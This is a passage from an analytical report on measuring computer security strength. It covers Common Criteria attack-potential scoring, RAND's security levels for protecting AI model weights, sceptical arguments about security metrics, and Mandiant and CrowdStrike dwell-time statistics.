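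The same scores are much less useful for predicting whether a single company will have an incident. In the example, 928 of the 1,000 lowest-rated companies would have no incident during the year, while 15 of the top-rated companies would have at least one. Yet rating firms sell their scores for decisions about individual companies. Bitsight (2018) recommends its ratings for assessing insurance applicants and for finding security problems at potential acquisitions.

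The raters can reply that lenders turn down individual borrowers because of their credit scores, though most people with poor scores would have repaid. A false alarm may also do little harm. If a bank has 2,000 suppliers and time to audit 100, it will find more problems by starting with the worst-rated than by choosing at random. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that when the aim is prevention, missing a future victim may matter more than troubling a safe company. These arguments justify looking more closely at companies with low ratings, but not skipping those with high ones.

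The data are also least informative about highly rated companies. Gallagher Re's model could identify the worst fifth of companies but struggled to distinguish between the other four-fifths, and companies with the best visible controls made about as many claims as those with merely good ones. A customer choosing between two well-run AI developers would therefore learn little from their ratings. A low predicted frequency of claims also would not show that either developer could resist a determined attack.

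## Rating a system by the class of attacker it can withstand

A developer that fears a determined attack can start by naming the attackers it is worried about. Several schemes rate a system by the most capable attacker it should stop. "Safe from criminal gangs but not from a leading intelligence agency" is more useful to a lawmaker than a maturity score of 3.7 or a security rating of 740. Such a rating also makes explicit an assumption about the attacker's skill that is easy to overlook in other measures. The Idaho team's times for a single machine, for example, depended heavily on that skill.

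RAND argues that the flexibility of frameworks such as NIST's may be acceptable when a company risks only its own money, but a stolen AI model could harm many other people. RAND also wanted to link specific security measures to AI developers' promises to stop particular attackers.

### Points for an attack on a product

Common Criteria is an international scheme in which laboratories test the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. Testers estimate the "attack potential" that an attack requires by adding up points for five factors. These are the main values in Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022):

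| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, three months 10, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

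An attack that scores 9 points or fewer requires only Basic potential. The higher bands are Enhanced-Basic (10 to 13), Moderate (14 to 19), High (20 to 24) and Beyond High (25 or more).

The methodology's worked example is a system that requires a pass number of four to six digits. No digit may repeat, and the system rejects runs such as 4567, which leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 − 14 = 5,026 four-digit numbers. The terminal locks after six wrong guesses, so a careful attacker makes five guesses every five minutes. The attack takes 2,513 guesses on average, or about 42 hours, which scores 1 point. The attacker needs no expertise, inside knowledge or special equipment, and nobody controls access to the terminals, so the other factors add nothing and the total is 1. If the system required six digits, there would be 30 times as many possibilities and the average attack would take about 52 days. It would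 then score 7 points, which is still in the Basic band.

Testers score each plausible attack on a product and try it out where necessary. One successful attack is enough to limit the product's rating. Suppose an expert (6 points) takes a month (4) to break a product using sensitive design documents (7), unlimited access (0) and specialised equipment (4). The attack scores 21, which is High. The product therefore fails the top grade of vulnerability testing, which requires resistance to attackers with High potential, but it can still pass the grade below. If the design documents later become public, the attack scores only 14 and the product no longer merits the lower grade either.

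The table makes testers' judgements more consistent and the reasons for a rating easier to check. But Common Criteria describes the values as "not mathematically proven" and allows testers to adjust them for different technologies. A product can also pass the top grade and still be broken by a state that spends years on an attack, or even by a lone expert who spends seven months on one, using public information and ordinary equipment with unlimited access. The expert's attack already scores 19 + 6 = 25, which is Beyond High.

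These ratings also handle combined attacks poorly. Common Criteria warns that several flaws may together justify a lower rating than each would alone, because one can make another easier to exploit. Slides by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association for secure chips and devices, list multi-part attacks as "not really considered". Stealing model weights usually takes several steps, so a developer can't determine its overall protection by adding up the ratings of the products it uses.

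For smart cards, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) gives separate points for finding an attack and for exploiting it. Testers add the two scores because a complete attack includes both phases. However, once someone has published a script, later attackers face little more than the exploitation phase, as does a state that already owns the tool. European laboratories still have an official version of the method in *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

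### Levels for industrial plants

IEC 62443, a series of international standards for industrial control systems, applies attacker-based levels to whole installations. It has four main levels:

| Level | The system should protect against |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violations |
| 2 | Deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | Sophisticated attacks with moderate resources, skills specific to industrial systems and moderate motivation |
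| 4 | Sophisticated attacks with extensive resources, skills specific to industrial systems and high motivation |

The owner of a plant divides it into zones and sets a target level for each. Suppliers state the level their products can support, and the owner then has to establish the level each zone has achieved. A product capable of level 3 could sit in a zone that achieves only level 1 if the installer never changed the product's default password.

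The levels do not quantify "moderate" or "extensive" resources, so two owners may imagine quite different attackers. Motivation is also hard to judge. Common Criteria leaves it out of the points table and notes that the probability of an attack is difficult to derive from motivation, except at the extremes.

### How RAND built its levels

RAND's scheme for model weights classes attackers by operational capacity, a scale from OC1 to OC5 that combines resources such as money, staff, skills and existing access. Each class has all the capacities of the classes below it. The scale rates operations rather than countries, so the same state might run a routine OC4 operation against one company and a top-priority OC5 operation against another. The class a developer faces depends partly on how badly a state wants its weights.

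RAND interviewed 32 experts: six government national security staff who specialise in information security, six people from the security industry, 14 employees of frontier AI companies, four former employees of such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. The experts had relevant knowledge, but many worked for companies that the levels would apply to.

The researchers then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to advance a theft of weights. They included a vector if they found evidence of its use in the real world, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported cases that were not public. One real-world case was the breach of LastPass, a password manager, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier.

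RAND scored each vector from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility) for each class of attacker. The score represents the likelihood that a single operation could use the vector successfully, given its abilities and its willingness to accept the cost and risk. An operation succeeds if it gets closer to the weights, even if it doesn't steal them. The experts gave estimates, commented on drafts and discussed the scores in workshops, though most commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND calls the result a conceptual "center of mass" of their opinions rather than a mathematical average.

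A measure against a vector goes into the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 for that vector. For example, if a vector scores 1 for OC1 to OC3, 2 for OC4 and 4 for OC5, the defence against it first appears at SL4. RAND found eight vectors that were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. It also adjusted the levels after further consultation, partly because some measures work better together and others provide a second line of defence.

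If experts split evenly between scores of 1 and 2 for criminal groups, rounding could decide whether the rule places a defence in SL3 or SL4. The scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection, plus any specific defence the attack is meant to overcome. They therefore show how easily an attacker could use a vector against a weakly defended company, but not how much harder the measures at SL3 or SL4 would make it.

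Each level includes all the measures of the levels below. RAND calls its lists of measures benchmarks, and these are some of their contents:

| Level | What the system should do | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely thwart amateur attempts (OC1) | Multifactor login and access logs |
| SL2 | Likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers, and outside security reviews |
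| SL3 | Likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3) | Copy-resistant software for using the weights, and two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | Specialised hardware for external interfaces, and four independent layers |
| SL5 | Plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations by the top such institutions (OC5) | A completely isolated network for storing weights, and eight independent layers |

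SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

### How much "likely" promises

The word "likely" makes the lower four levels probabilistic, but RAND gives no probability. Suppose it means that a system stops 90 per cent of operations. If ten independent operations target the system, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. If the system stops only 70 per cent, that chance is less than 3 per cent. RAND notes of its feasibility scores that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. It says the top cyber-capable nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, though not all against one company.

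The word "most" weakens the guarantee further, because a system could meet the definition of SL4 even if a substantial minority of standard state operations would succeed against it, and one success is enough to lose the weights for good. The definition of SL5 is weaker still, because a company meets it if it can plausibly claim to stop most of the relevant operations. The definitions therefore don't imply that a system at SL5 is as sure to stop an OC5 operation as one at SL1 is to stop an amateur.

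RAND had reason to be cautious about the upper levels. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3, but they disagreed more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. They also agreed much less about the abilities of OC4 and OC5 attackers than about those of the lower classes.

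Several experts insisted that model weights can't be secure unless the developer cuts the number of people with access to them to a few dozen at most. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The experts also agreed more about which measures belonged in each benchmark than about which ones provided the most protection. An assessor who finds one measure missing therefore can't easily tell from the benchmark how much that weakens the developer's security.

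RAND's benchmarks are estimates of the minimum a system needs at each level. RAND describes them as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and security teams should adapt them to their own circumstances. A company that does something different may be just as secure.

### Longer lists and new levels in 2026

Later work has turned parts of the scheme into more detailed requirements. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) sets out 262 controls for protecting weights against organised cybercrime and insiders. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND adapted them from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue that US government agencies already use, and designed them for developers to introduce in stages over six to 12 months.

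The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is drafting a standard for the top level with security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. It wants developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker as comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge. These people spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation, and they can use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades.

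The draft also builds on NIST's catalogue, but as an overlay that lists only what a developer must add or change, so organisations that already follow the catalogue can see what is new. This first version concentrates on requirements that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and specialised hardware. Systems that handle the weights directly would sit in enclosures inside a larger network with no outside connections, and a physical limit would restrict how fast data could leave each enclosure. Only code that the organisation had tested and signed could run inside.

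Thiergart and colleagues say that SL5 also needs many controls that the draft does not yet include. They don't know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure long-distance connections between sites against a state or reliably detect malicious material hidden in training data. A developer could therefore meet every requirement in version 0.1 without reaching SL5.

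The draft also covers more than RAND's original 2024 levels, which deal with the theft of weights. The task force also wants to protect research, software and the data that go into and come out of models, and to prevent sabotage. A system could keep its weights secret from a state but fail to stop that state from corrupting its training data.

RAND said in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities that it says developers could build today with proven technologies. The facilities would run trained models with fixed software, restricted physical access and limited connections, using devices that let data flow in only one direction. Thiergart and colleagues, by contrast, found that current commercial AI chips fell short of their draft's requirements and that the missing features would take years to develop.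 The two positions don't directly contradict each other, because the draft also covers training and research, which need more flexibility than running finished models. But a developer that says it has "an SL5 facility" would need to explain what the facility does.

A security level should also be defined by what the attacker wants, in addition to the attacker's class. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes five parallel levels for the techniques and know-how used to build better models. It uses the same five classes of attacker but lists 44 attack vectors. Unlike a file of weights, an important idea can leak through a conversation or a conference talk, and the experts consulted for the paper considered human intelligence threats highly feasible for attackers of every class.

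Protecting these ideas depends mainly on dividing information so that few people know the whole. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas. It would still need to secure its weights to a suitable level before adding the measures for ideas, because stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them. The framework describes what a given level of protection would probably require, and leaves each company to decide which ideas deserve it.

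### An outcome and a list of controls

People use "SL3" to mean either an outcome (a cybercrime syndicate or an insider would probably fail to steal the weights) or a list of controls that the company has in place. The list is easier to assess than the outcome, just as compliance is easier to assess than strength. But a company might have all 262 of RAND's controls and still lose its weights through a route that nobody considered, so a rating needs evidence that the controls produce the outcome.

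Common Criteria ties a rating fairly directly to resistance to attack, at least for a single product. Testers attack the product, and if they break it with less effort than the claimed rating implies, the rating is wrong, regardless of the documentation. If they fail to break it, that is weaker evidence, since a better team might succeed, but it is still evidence about the product itself.

RAND's evidence is less direct. Its real-world cases are evidence that attackers use these vectors, but not that the recommended measures would stop them. LastPass might have avoided its breach if the employee's software had been up to date, but the attacker might have found another way in. RAND relied mostly on the experts to judge whether a whole set of measures would defeat a class of attacker, and they disagreed most about the attackers that are hardest to stop.

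Realistic tests could provide stronger evidence for a rating at the lower levels. The SL3 benchmark calls for an elite, well-funded outside team with access to the system's design and code, and the team would also test insider threats. If several such teams failed to reach the weights, a developer would have some reason to believe that a criminal group would fail too. No developer could test SL5 by hiring a thousand people with a state's infrastructure and several years to work. Smaller teams could still try individual attacks that such an operation might use, and a success would disprove the SL5 claim. If they failed, the developer would still have to rely on expert judgement about what the full operation could do.

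## The case that security strength cannot be measured

Some researchers doubt that anyone can measure the security strength of even an ordinary computer system, let alone one that must withstand the most capable attackers. Several of their reasons would hold no matter how much data people collected.

### Brittle software

In August 2006 Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, took the sceptical side in a debate at a workshop on security metrics. Engineers can say how much load a structure will bear, and building codes rely on this. According to Geer's *MetriCon 1.0*, Bellovin argued that nobody could answer "How strong is it?" for software in the same way. He called software brittle because any program, including security software, may contain a flaw, and a single flaw can defeat it completely.

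Owners usually respond by adding layers of defence, but Bellovin objected that the attacker's effort grows only in proportion to the number of layers. A thief facing a combination lock with four ten-digit dials may have to try all 10,000 combinations if he learns nothing until all four digits are right. If each dial clicks at the correct digit, he needs at most 40 tries. Layers of software resemble the clicking dials, because an attacker usually knows when he has broken through one and can start on the next. He may also be able to buy a copy of each product and practise at home. If every layer is easy to break, a few more layers add little security. Bellovin expected this to remain true until programs could repair themselves.

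One member of the audience accepted that all software has bugs but asked how anyone was then supposed to make decisions. Needing metrics doesn't show that they are possible. A better reply is that while an attacker's effort adds up across layers, his chances of escaping detection at each layer multiply. If, for illustration, five layers each have an independent 30 per cent chance of detecting him, he evades all five with probability 0.7^5, or about 17 per cent. Layers can therefore reinforce each other as Bellovin wanted, provided that the alarms don't share a blind spot and the defenders respond in time.

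Bellovin's argument also depends on a rough measurement, that each layer costs little to break. Offering a reward for new flaws, as Schechter proposed, could test this for a particular product. The argument is a good reason not to add up the strengths of layers, but it doesn't rule out measuring the strength of a single layer.

### Models that nobody had checked

In *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009), Vilhelm Verendel of Chalmers University of Technology made the more modest complaint that it was "strikingly unclear" whether most methods for expressing security in numbers were valid. He surveyed a large part of the research on such methods from 1981 to 2008 and classified it by its perspective on security, what it tried to quantify, what it assumed and how the researchers had validated it. Researchers had borrowed many assumptions from fields such as economics and reliability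 theory, with little evidence that they held for systems in use.

One such import is the exponential distribution, which was not the best fit for Holm's records of intrusions. Verendel's *Some Problems in Quantified Security* adds that people don't always handle numbers rationally, so even a valid figure for risk might lead to a poor decision.

Shostack, in *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis*, replies that "security" is too broad a term. A number cannot correctly represent a person's health, but many aspects of health are worth measuring. Bob Blakley, an analyst at the 2006 workshop, had made a similar point about blood pressure, temperature and pulse. They need not cause an illness, but it is hard to fall ill without at least one of them changing. A reader's comment under Shostack's post quotes Verendel as saying that he was not rejecting quantification as an idea.

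Another reader predicted that repeating the survey in 2019 would turn up many more papers but still no firm conclusion. The prediction now looks too pessimistic about breach probabilities, because insurance brokers have tested security ratings against later incidents at thousands of firms. It looks about right for models of attackers' effort and time, which researchers have seldom checked against real attacks.

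Verendel's criticism applies to comparisons as much as to absolute scores, since a claim that one design is stronger than another also needs checking. But researchers can answer the criticism for one metric at a time by collecting evidence.

### Claims that no observation can refute

Some claims about security cannot be refuted by any evidence. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues that a successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because an attack may still come later. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, had used a password of six lower-case letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That record doesn't refute the claim that a thief will guess the password, unless the claim specifies by when.

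By Herley's argument, this asymmetry means that new information can add a control to the list of security requirements but can never remove one. Suppose an expert claims that random passwords of more than 40 characters are sufficient to prevent guessing. One correct guess would refute the claim. If the expert instead claims that such passwords are necessary, critics would have to find a shorter password that is secure, and no observation can establish that any password is secure.

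The list can eventually become impossible to follow. Using a different password for every account is enough to stop a breach at one from spreading to the others. But a user with 100 accounts and random 40-bit passwords would have to memorise 4,525 bits: 4,000 for the passwords and about 525 for which password belongs to which account. Herley compares this to learning pi to 1,362 places. He also sees no objective way to decide which rules to drop. In a survey he cites, 231 security experts differed greatly over which recommendations mattered most.

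Claiming only that a control "improves security" doesn't solve the problem. If people who use the control suffer as many thefts as people who don't, its advocates can say that it is a backup, like the lifeboats on a ship that hasn't sunk, or that attackers are using a cheaper method for now. They can also say that the attack is rare, and that if it hits one user in a million each year, a fair comparison might require millions of users and several years.

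Herley's partial answer is to state in advance when a control should make an observable difference. The condition "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because nobody can show that an attacker was motivated enough. A developer could instead predict that a named outside team, with the design documents and 60 days, will reach a dummy file of weights if a certain control is off and fail if it is on, and a test could disprove either half of that prediction.

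RAND's security levels include claims about both sufficiency and necessity. One claim is that a set of measures will probably be sufficient to stop a cybercrime syndicate, and a theft would be evidence against it. RAND also describes the benchmarks as minimums, which implies that each measure is necessary. If a developer omits one measure and nothing is stolen, that does not show the measure was unnecessary.

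*Guarantees in Security* (2024) responds to the lack of certainty by proposing that security claims should evolve through counterexamples, as the philosopher Karl Popper thought scientific theories do. Researchers would state a claim, look for an attack that breaks it, and revise the claim when they find one. This works well for claims that a defence is sufficient, but it doesn't help with claims that a control is necessary, because refuting one would require a system known to be secure without that control.

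### What a science of security would need

Herley and van Oorschot (2017), in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, ask researchers to distinguish mathematical proof from generalisation based on observation. A proof is certain, but it establishes only what already follows from its assumptions. Generalising from observation produces new knowledge about the world, though the next observation may contradict it. A proof about a computer system therefore can't establish that the real system matches the mathematical model.

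They also want researchers to judge a model by its predictions, whether or not its assumptions look reasonable. A formula for falling objects that ignores air resistance works for a brick but fails for a feather, and people learn this by dropping them. The same applies to EASI's bell curve, which may work for doors but fail for software.

In the blog post *What is science, science of security*, rdcheung (2017) says that a theory should also predict more as time passes, and complains that researchers ask the same questions every year. Security metrics do poorly by this standard, since they were still on lists of unsolved research problems in 2015.

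Defenders of security research object that the critics ask for experiments nobody can run. *Practicing a Science of Security* (2017) argues that structured observations can serve instead. The comparisons of ratings with later insurance claims are observations of this kind. Herley and van Oorschot don't want to hold all security work to strict scientific rules either, because much of it is engineering. But engineers also learn by regularly seeing results, and the owner of a system that nobody has seriously attacked sees very few.

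### Opponents who can read the score

A storm doesn't inspect a sea wall before it arrives, but an attacker can find out which methods a metric covers and use others. At the 2006 workshop, Geer and Blakley agreed that there is no probability distribution for a "sentient opponent". Suppose a score covers methods that accounted for 80 per cent of last year's attacks. A company with perfect marks would have stopped those attacks. If half of the attackers who relied on those methods switch to others, the same company will stop only 40 per cent this year, with its marks unchanged. (These figures are invented.)

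Blakley proposed replacing probabilities with game theory, which analyses how opponents respond to each other. *Towards Foundational Security Metrics* (Mansourzadeh and Somayaji, 2024) objects that such games have fixed rules, while attackers regularly invent new moves. Herley is more hopeful about probabilities, because attackers have limited knowledge and switching methods usually takes effort or money. The insurance studies support him on ordinary crime, because ratings from the start of a year would hardly have predicted that year's claims if criminals had adapted quickly and easily. A state that badly wants one company's weights has much less reason to be deterred by the effort or expense.

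Staff also change their behaviour in response to metrics. Julisch cites complaints that security metrics tend to become ends in themselves. At the workshop, Wayne Jansen of NIST asked how anyone could tell whether a help desk with a good clearance score had solved its problems or skipped the work. Likewise, a team told to fix 95 per cent of 1,000 known flaws could meet its target and leave the 50 hardest, which might include the ones on the server that holds the weights. Kawika Daguio, who had worked in banking, recommended nominal and ordinal measures because ratio scales invite comparisons and interference from the rest of the organisation, although scientists usually prefer ratio scales because they allow comparisons.

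Testers who adapt make a measure harder to game. A safe maker can't pass UL's test by strengthening a published list of weak points, because the testers choose where to attack. Companies can test their networks in a similar way with a red team, experts who try to break in. Sanders said in a keynote talk that red teams find useful problems but provide too small a sample to quantify security. Red teams are still useful for checking a score that looks suspiciously good.

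People may game any metric, relative or absolute, once pay or contracts depend on it. The harm depends on how people use the metric, though, and a company can limit that harm by changing the tests or hiding some of them from the staff being tested.

### Strength that falls while the system stays the same

Mansourzadeh and Somayaji argue that security is relative to what attackers know, so a system can become weaker without changing. Their main example is address space layout randomisation, which moves a program's data to unpredictable places in memory. When it was new, it stopped nearly all attacks that exploited a common type of memory flaw, because those attacks relied on knowing where things were. Attackers then developed methods such as heap spraying, which fills memory with copies of malicious code so that a jump to a guessed address is likely to land on one. These methods are more complicated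 and don't always work, but they made knowledge of the old flaws useful again.

The paper expresses the benefit of such a defence as

(V(K) − V(K′)) / V(K)

where V(K) is the value of the attacker's knowledge without the defence and V(K′) is its value with it. Suppose an attacker knows a flaw that would let him into 100 machines, and randomisation cuts this to five. The defence scores 0.95. If a new technique later gets him into 60, the score falls to 0.40. These numbers are invented, and Mansourzadeh and Somayaji concede that nobody can calculate the score for a real system. They offer it as a way to think about other metrics, and expect most static defences to follow the same path.

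Assessors can partly address this problem by dating their ratings and repeating the tests. The Common Criteria points system already allows for this when design documents become public. But assessors can only account for knowledge that has become visible. If a state finds a flaw and keeps it secret, the owner's rating will be wrong from that day, and the owner may never find out.

### What the sceptics leave standing

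None of these arguments rules out every metric. The arguments from brittleness, unfalsifiability and attackers' knowledge are strongest against a single, permanent score for a whole system's strength. Every metric needs validation and can be gamed, but better evidence and more careful use can reduce both problems.

A comparison between two designs can still hold when errors affect both equally. But Herley's argument applies whenever someone calls one design "more secure" without saying what difference people should observe. A new attack technique can also reverse their ranking if it works on only one design.

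Even for a whole system, it is sometimes possible to set a bound under stated assumptions, such as the minimum time a thief would need to copy a file if they could use only one connection. Herley distinguishes between two kinds of assumption in such reasoning. If the company wrongly assumes that attackers can't do something, a successful attack will reveal the mistake, though for model weights that may happen only after the theft. Nothing will reveal the mistake if the company wrongly assumes that attackers can do something, so it may go on paying for a defence against an attack that nobody can carry out.

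Proofs about small components offer more certainty. Swierzy and Pohl (2025) quote the cryptographer Hugo Krawczyk in a set of slides as holding that there cannot be empirical evidence that a design is secure, which leaves proof as the obvious alternative. Herley's example is Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret key while others listen. Its proof assumes that a certain calculation is too hard for any attacker, and it does not imply that Diffie-Hellman is the only safe method. The proof also covers only the attacks its model allows, so it would remain correct even if a flaw like Heartbleed exposed the resulting key.

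## What dwell time, breakout time and detection figures show

A proof can't show whether a company's staff would notice a real intruder. But incident response firms, which companies hire to investigate break-ins and remove attackers, have seen many companies notice one or fail to. Some of these firms publish yearly figures on how long attackers went unnoticed or how fast they moved.

### What the firms count

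The best-known figure is dwell time, the number of days an attacker is present in a system before anyone detects him. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a report by Google's security firm Mandiant, counts from the earliest malicious activity that investigators can find until the organisation discovers the intrusion or hears of it from someone else, such as the police, another security firm or the attacker. Mandiant then reports the median. The latest figures cover targeted attacks it investigated in 2025, so an intrusion that began in 2022 and was discovered in 2025 counts towards 2025.

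Breakout time measures the attacker's speed, and the published figure is a mean. CrowdStrike (2026) measures it from initial access. CrowdStrike's *2019 Global Threat Report Shows It Takes Innovation and Speed to Win* (2019) measured it from the intruder's first compromise of an endpoint, meaning a machine such as a laptop or server. An intruder who logs in to an online service with a stolen password has gained access without compromising an endpoint, so the two definitions can give different times for the same attack.

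Mandiant also measures the hand-off time when one criminal group breaks into a system and another takes over. It runs from the first group's earliest activity in the system to the second group's.

### Fifteen years of dwell times

Mandiant's median dwell time fell from 416 days in 2011 to 10 in 2023, and has since risen to 14. The three middle columns give medians in days:

| Year | All cases | Organisation found it | Outsider reported it | Share the organisation found |
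|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – | – | 6% |
| 2012 | 243 | – | – | 37% |
| 2013 | 229 | – | – | 33% |
| 2014 | 205 | – | – | 31% |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 | 47% |
| 2016 | 99 | 80 | 107 | 53% |
| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 186 | 62% |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 184 | 59% |
| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 141 | 47% |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 | 59% |
| 2021 | 21 | 18 | 28 | 53% |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 46% |
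| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 | 52% |

Some of the long fall in median dwell time is probably a real improvement. A change in the share of intrusions that organisations find themselves doesn't explain all of it, because the median fell steeply both for those intrusions and for the rest.

The last column is a poor guide to how quickly organisations detect attacks. They found 52 per cent of intrusions themselves in 2025, up from 43 per cent the year before, but they had found 62 per cent in 2017, when the overall median dwell time was 101 days. The share can also change even if companies' own detection stays the same. For instance, it will fall if the police warn more victims.

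### How the median can rise while detection improves

Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days largely to espionage and to North Korean IT workers, who take jobs under false or stolen identities to earn money for their government. Both kinds of case had a median dwell time of 122 days. Espionage groups made up 16 per cent of the groups Mandiant encountered in 2025, up from 8 per cent, while the share of financially motivated groups fell from 55 to 41 per cent.

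A change in the mix of cases can have a surprisingly large effect on a median. Suppose that a firm investigates 100 break-ins in each of two years (all the figures are invented):

| | Criminal cases | Espionage cases | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 60, each lasting 5 days | 40, each lasting 130 days | 5 days | 55 days |
| Second year | 45, each lasting 4 days | 55, each lasting 122 days | 122 days | 68.9 days |

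Defenders caught both kinds of attacker faster in the second year, yet the median rose from 5 days to 122 because the middle case was now an espionage case. The mean also rose, but by less. The firm could correct for this by applying the second year's times to the first year's mix of cases. The mean would then be (60 × 4 + 40 × 122)/100 = 51.2 days, down from 55, which correctly shows an improvement.

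A change in the mix of cases can also make defenders look better than they are. If the mix had shifted from 40 criminal cases to 60 and both kinds of case had kept their first-year lengths, the median would have dropped from 130 days to 5 without anyone detecting anything sooner.

Mandiant's real figures changed less. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of intrusions discovered within a week fell from 45.1 to 41.5 per cent, but the share that lasted more than six months also fell, from 13.4 to 11.6 per cent. A manager who cares most about spies hiding for years could reasonably call 2025 slightly better than 2024, despite the higher median.

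Kutscher (2026), the head of Mandiant's consulting business, offers another explanation in the blog post *M-Trends 2026*, suggesting that the rise likely reflects attackers' growing sophistication, particularly in evading defences. Both explanations could be partly right. To separate them, one would have to compare 2024 cases with 2025 cases for each kind of attacker, including espionage groups.

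### Attackers who announce themselves

Extortionists end the dwell time themselves, because they have to contact the victim to get paid. In 2025, the organisation learned of the intrusion from the attacker in 14 per cent of Mandiant's cases, and the median dwell time in those cases was seven days. That figure measures how long the attackers needed before they were ready to make their demands, so a company with no alarms could have had the same result.

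Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays, is the clearest example of why a longer dwell time doesn't necessarily mean worse detection. Victims learned of 44 per cent of these intrusions from the attacker, after a median of five days. When they found the intrusion themselves, the median was 12 days. The two groups may have faced different attackers, and some victims that found the intrusion themselves may have stopped an attack that would otherwise have continued.

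Ransomware accounts for only some of the short dwell times. It made up just 13 per cent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. Among the remaining cases, 40.5 per cent were discovered within a week and another 18.7 per cent within 30 days, so the median would still be under a month without ransomware.

### Intrusions with no end date, or no start date

Dwell time statistics leave out intrusions that nobody has detected. If one is eventually found, it often adds a very long dwell time, so better detection can raise a company's mean dwell time, just as it can raise its incident count. Suppose a company catches nine intruders after five days each and misses a tenth. Its mean dwell time is five days. If it then installs better monitoring and finds the tenth intruder after 400 days, the mean rises to 44.5 days.

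A few long cases can dominate a mean across many companies too. Mitchell (2020), in *CrowdStrike report warns that cyber aggressors are sharpening their tools*, gives CrowdStrike's average dwell time for 2019 as 95 days, up from 85. Without the breaches that lasted more than a year, the average drops to about 60 days, according to CrowdStrike's *Know Your Attackers* (2020). Assuming those breaches averaged 500 days, they would be only about 8 per cent of the cases. Mandiant's median for the same year was 56 days. Medians are much less sensitive to a few very long cases, so the lower figure doesn't show that Mandiant's clients detected attackers sooner than CrowdStrike's.

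The start of an intrusion can also be hard to establish. Mandiant gives the example of BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that lets attackers return to a network and issue commands. A suspected Chinese espionage group installed it on network equipment and other devices that can't run ordinary detection software. The group then used valid passwords, so its activity looked like a system administrator's. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average, but many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days to save money. Even logs kept for 360 days would not cover the start of an average BRICKSTORM intrusion.

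If investigators see only the last 90 days of such an intrusion, they may record 90 days instead of 393. That wouldn't change the overall median of 14 days, because 90 is still above it. But it could make the espionage median of 122 days too low, because some intrusions recorded as shorter than that may have lasted longer. Investigators can sometimes find older traces on the machines themselves, but one suspected state group that Mandiant investigated altered file dates and removed system log entries.

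Neither firm's cases are a random sample of break-ins. A company that removes an intruder within an hour may see no reason to pay for an investigation, and a company that never notices an intruder won't request one. Mandiant's sample therefore probably leaves out some of the best detection as well as the worst, and its figures can't show which omission skews them more. The 2025 cases came most often from technology companies (17 per cent) and financial firms (14.6 per cent). These companies may have more to spend on detection than a typical victim, and may also attract more capable attackers.

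### How much faster attackers have become

CrowdStrike's breakout times have fluctuated so much that they are hard to read as a trend. The average across all intrusions rose from one hour and 58 minutes in 2017 to four hours and 37 minutes in 2018, TechTarget reported. Infosecurity Magazine's *Concern as Attacker “Breakout” Time Halves in 2020* gives around nine hours for 2019 and four hours and 28 minutes for 2020. The 29-minute average for 2025 covers only criminal groups. CrowdStrike (2026) calls it a 65 per cent increase in speed over 2024, which implies a 2024 average of about 48 minutes.

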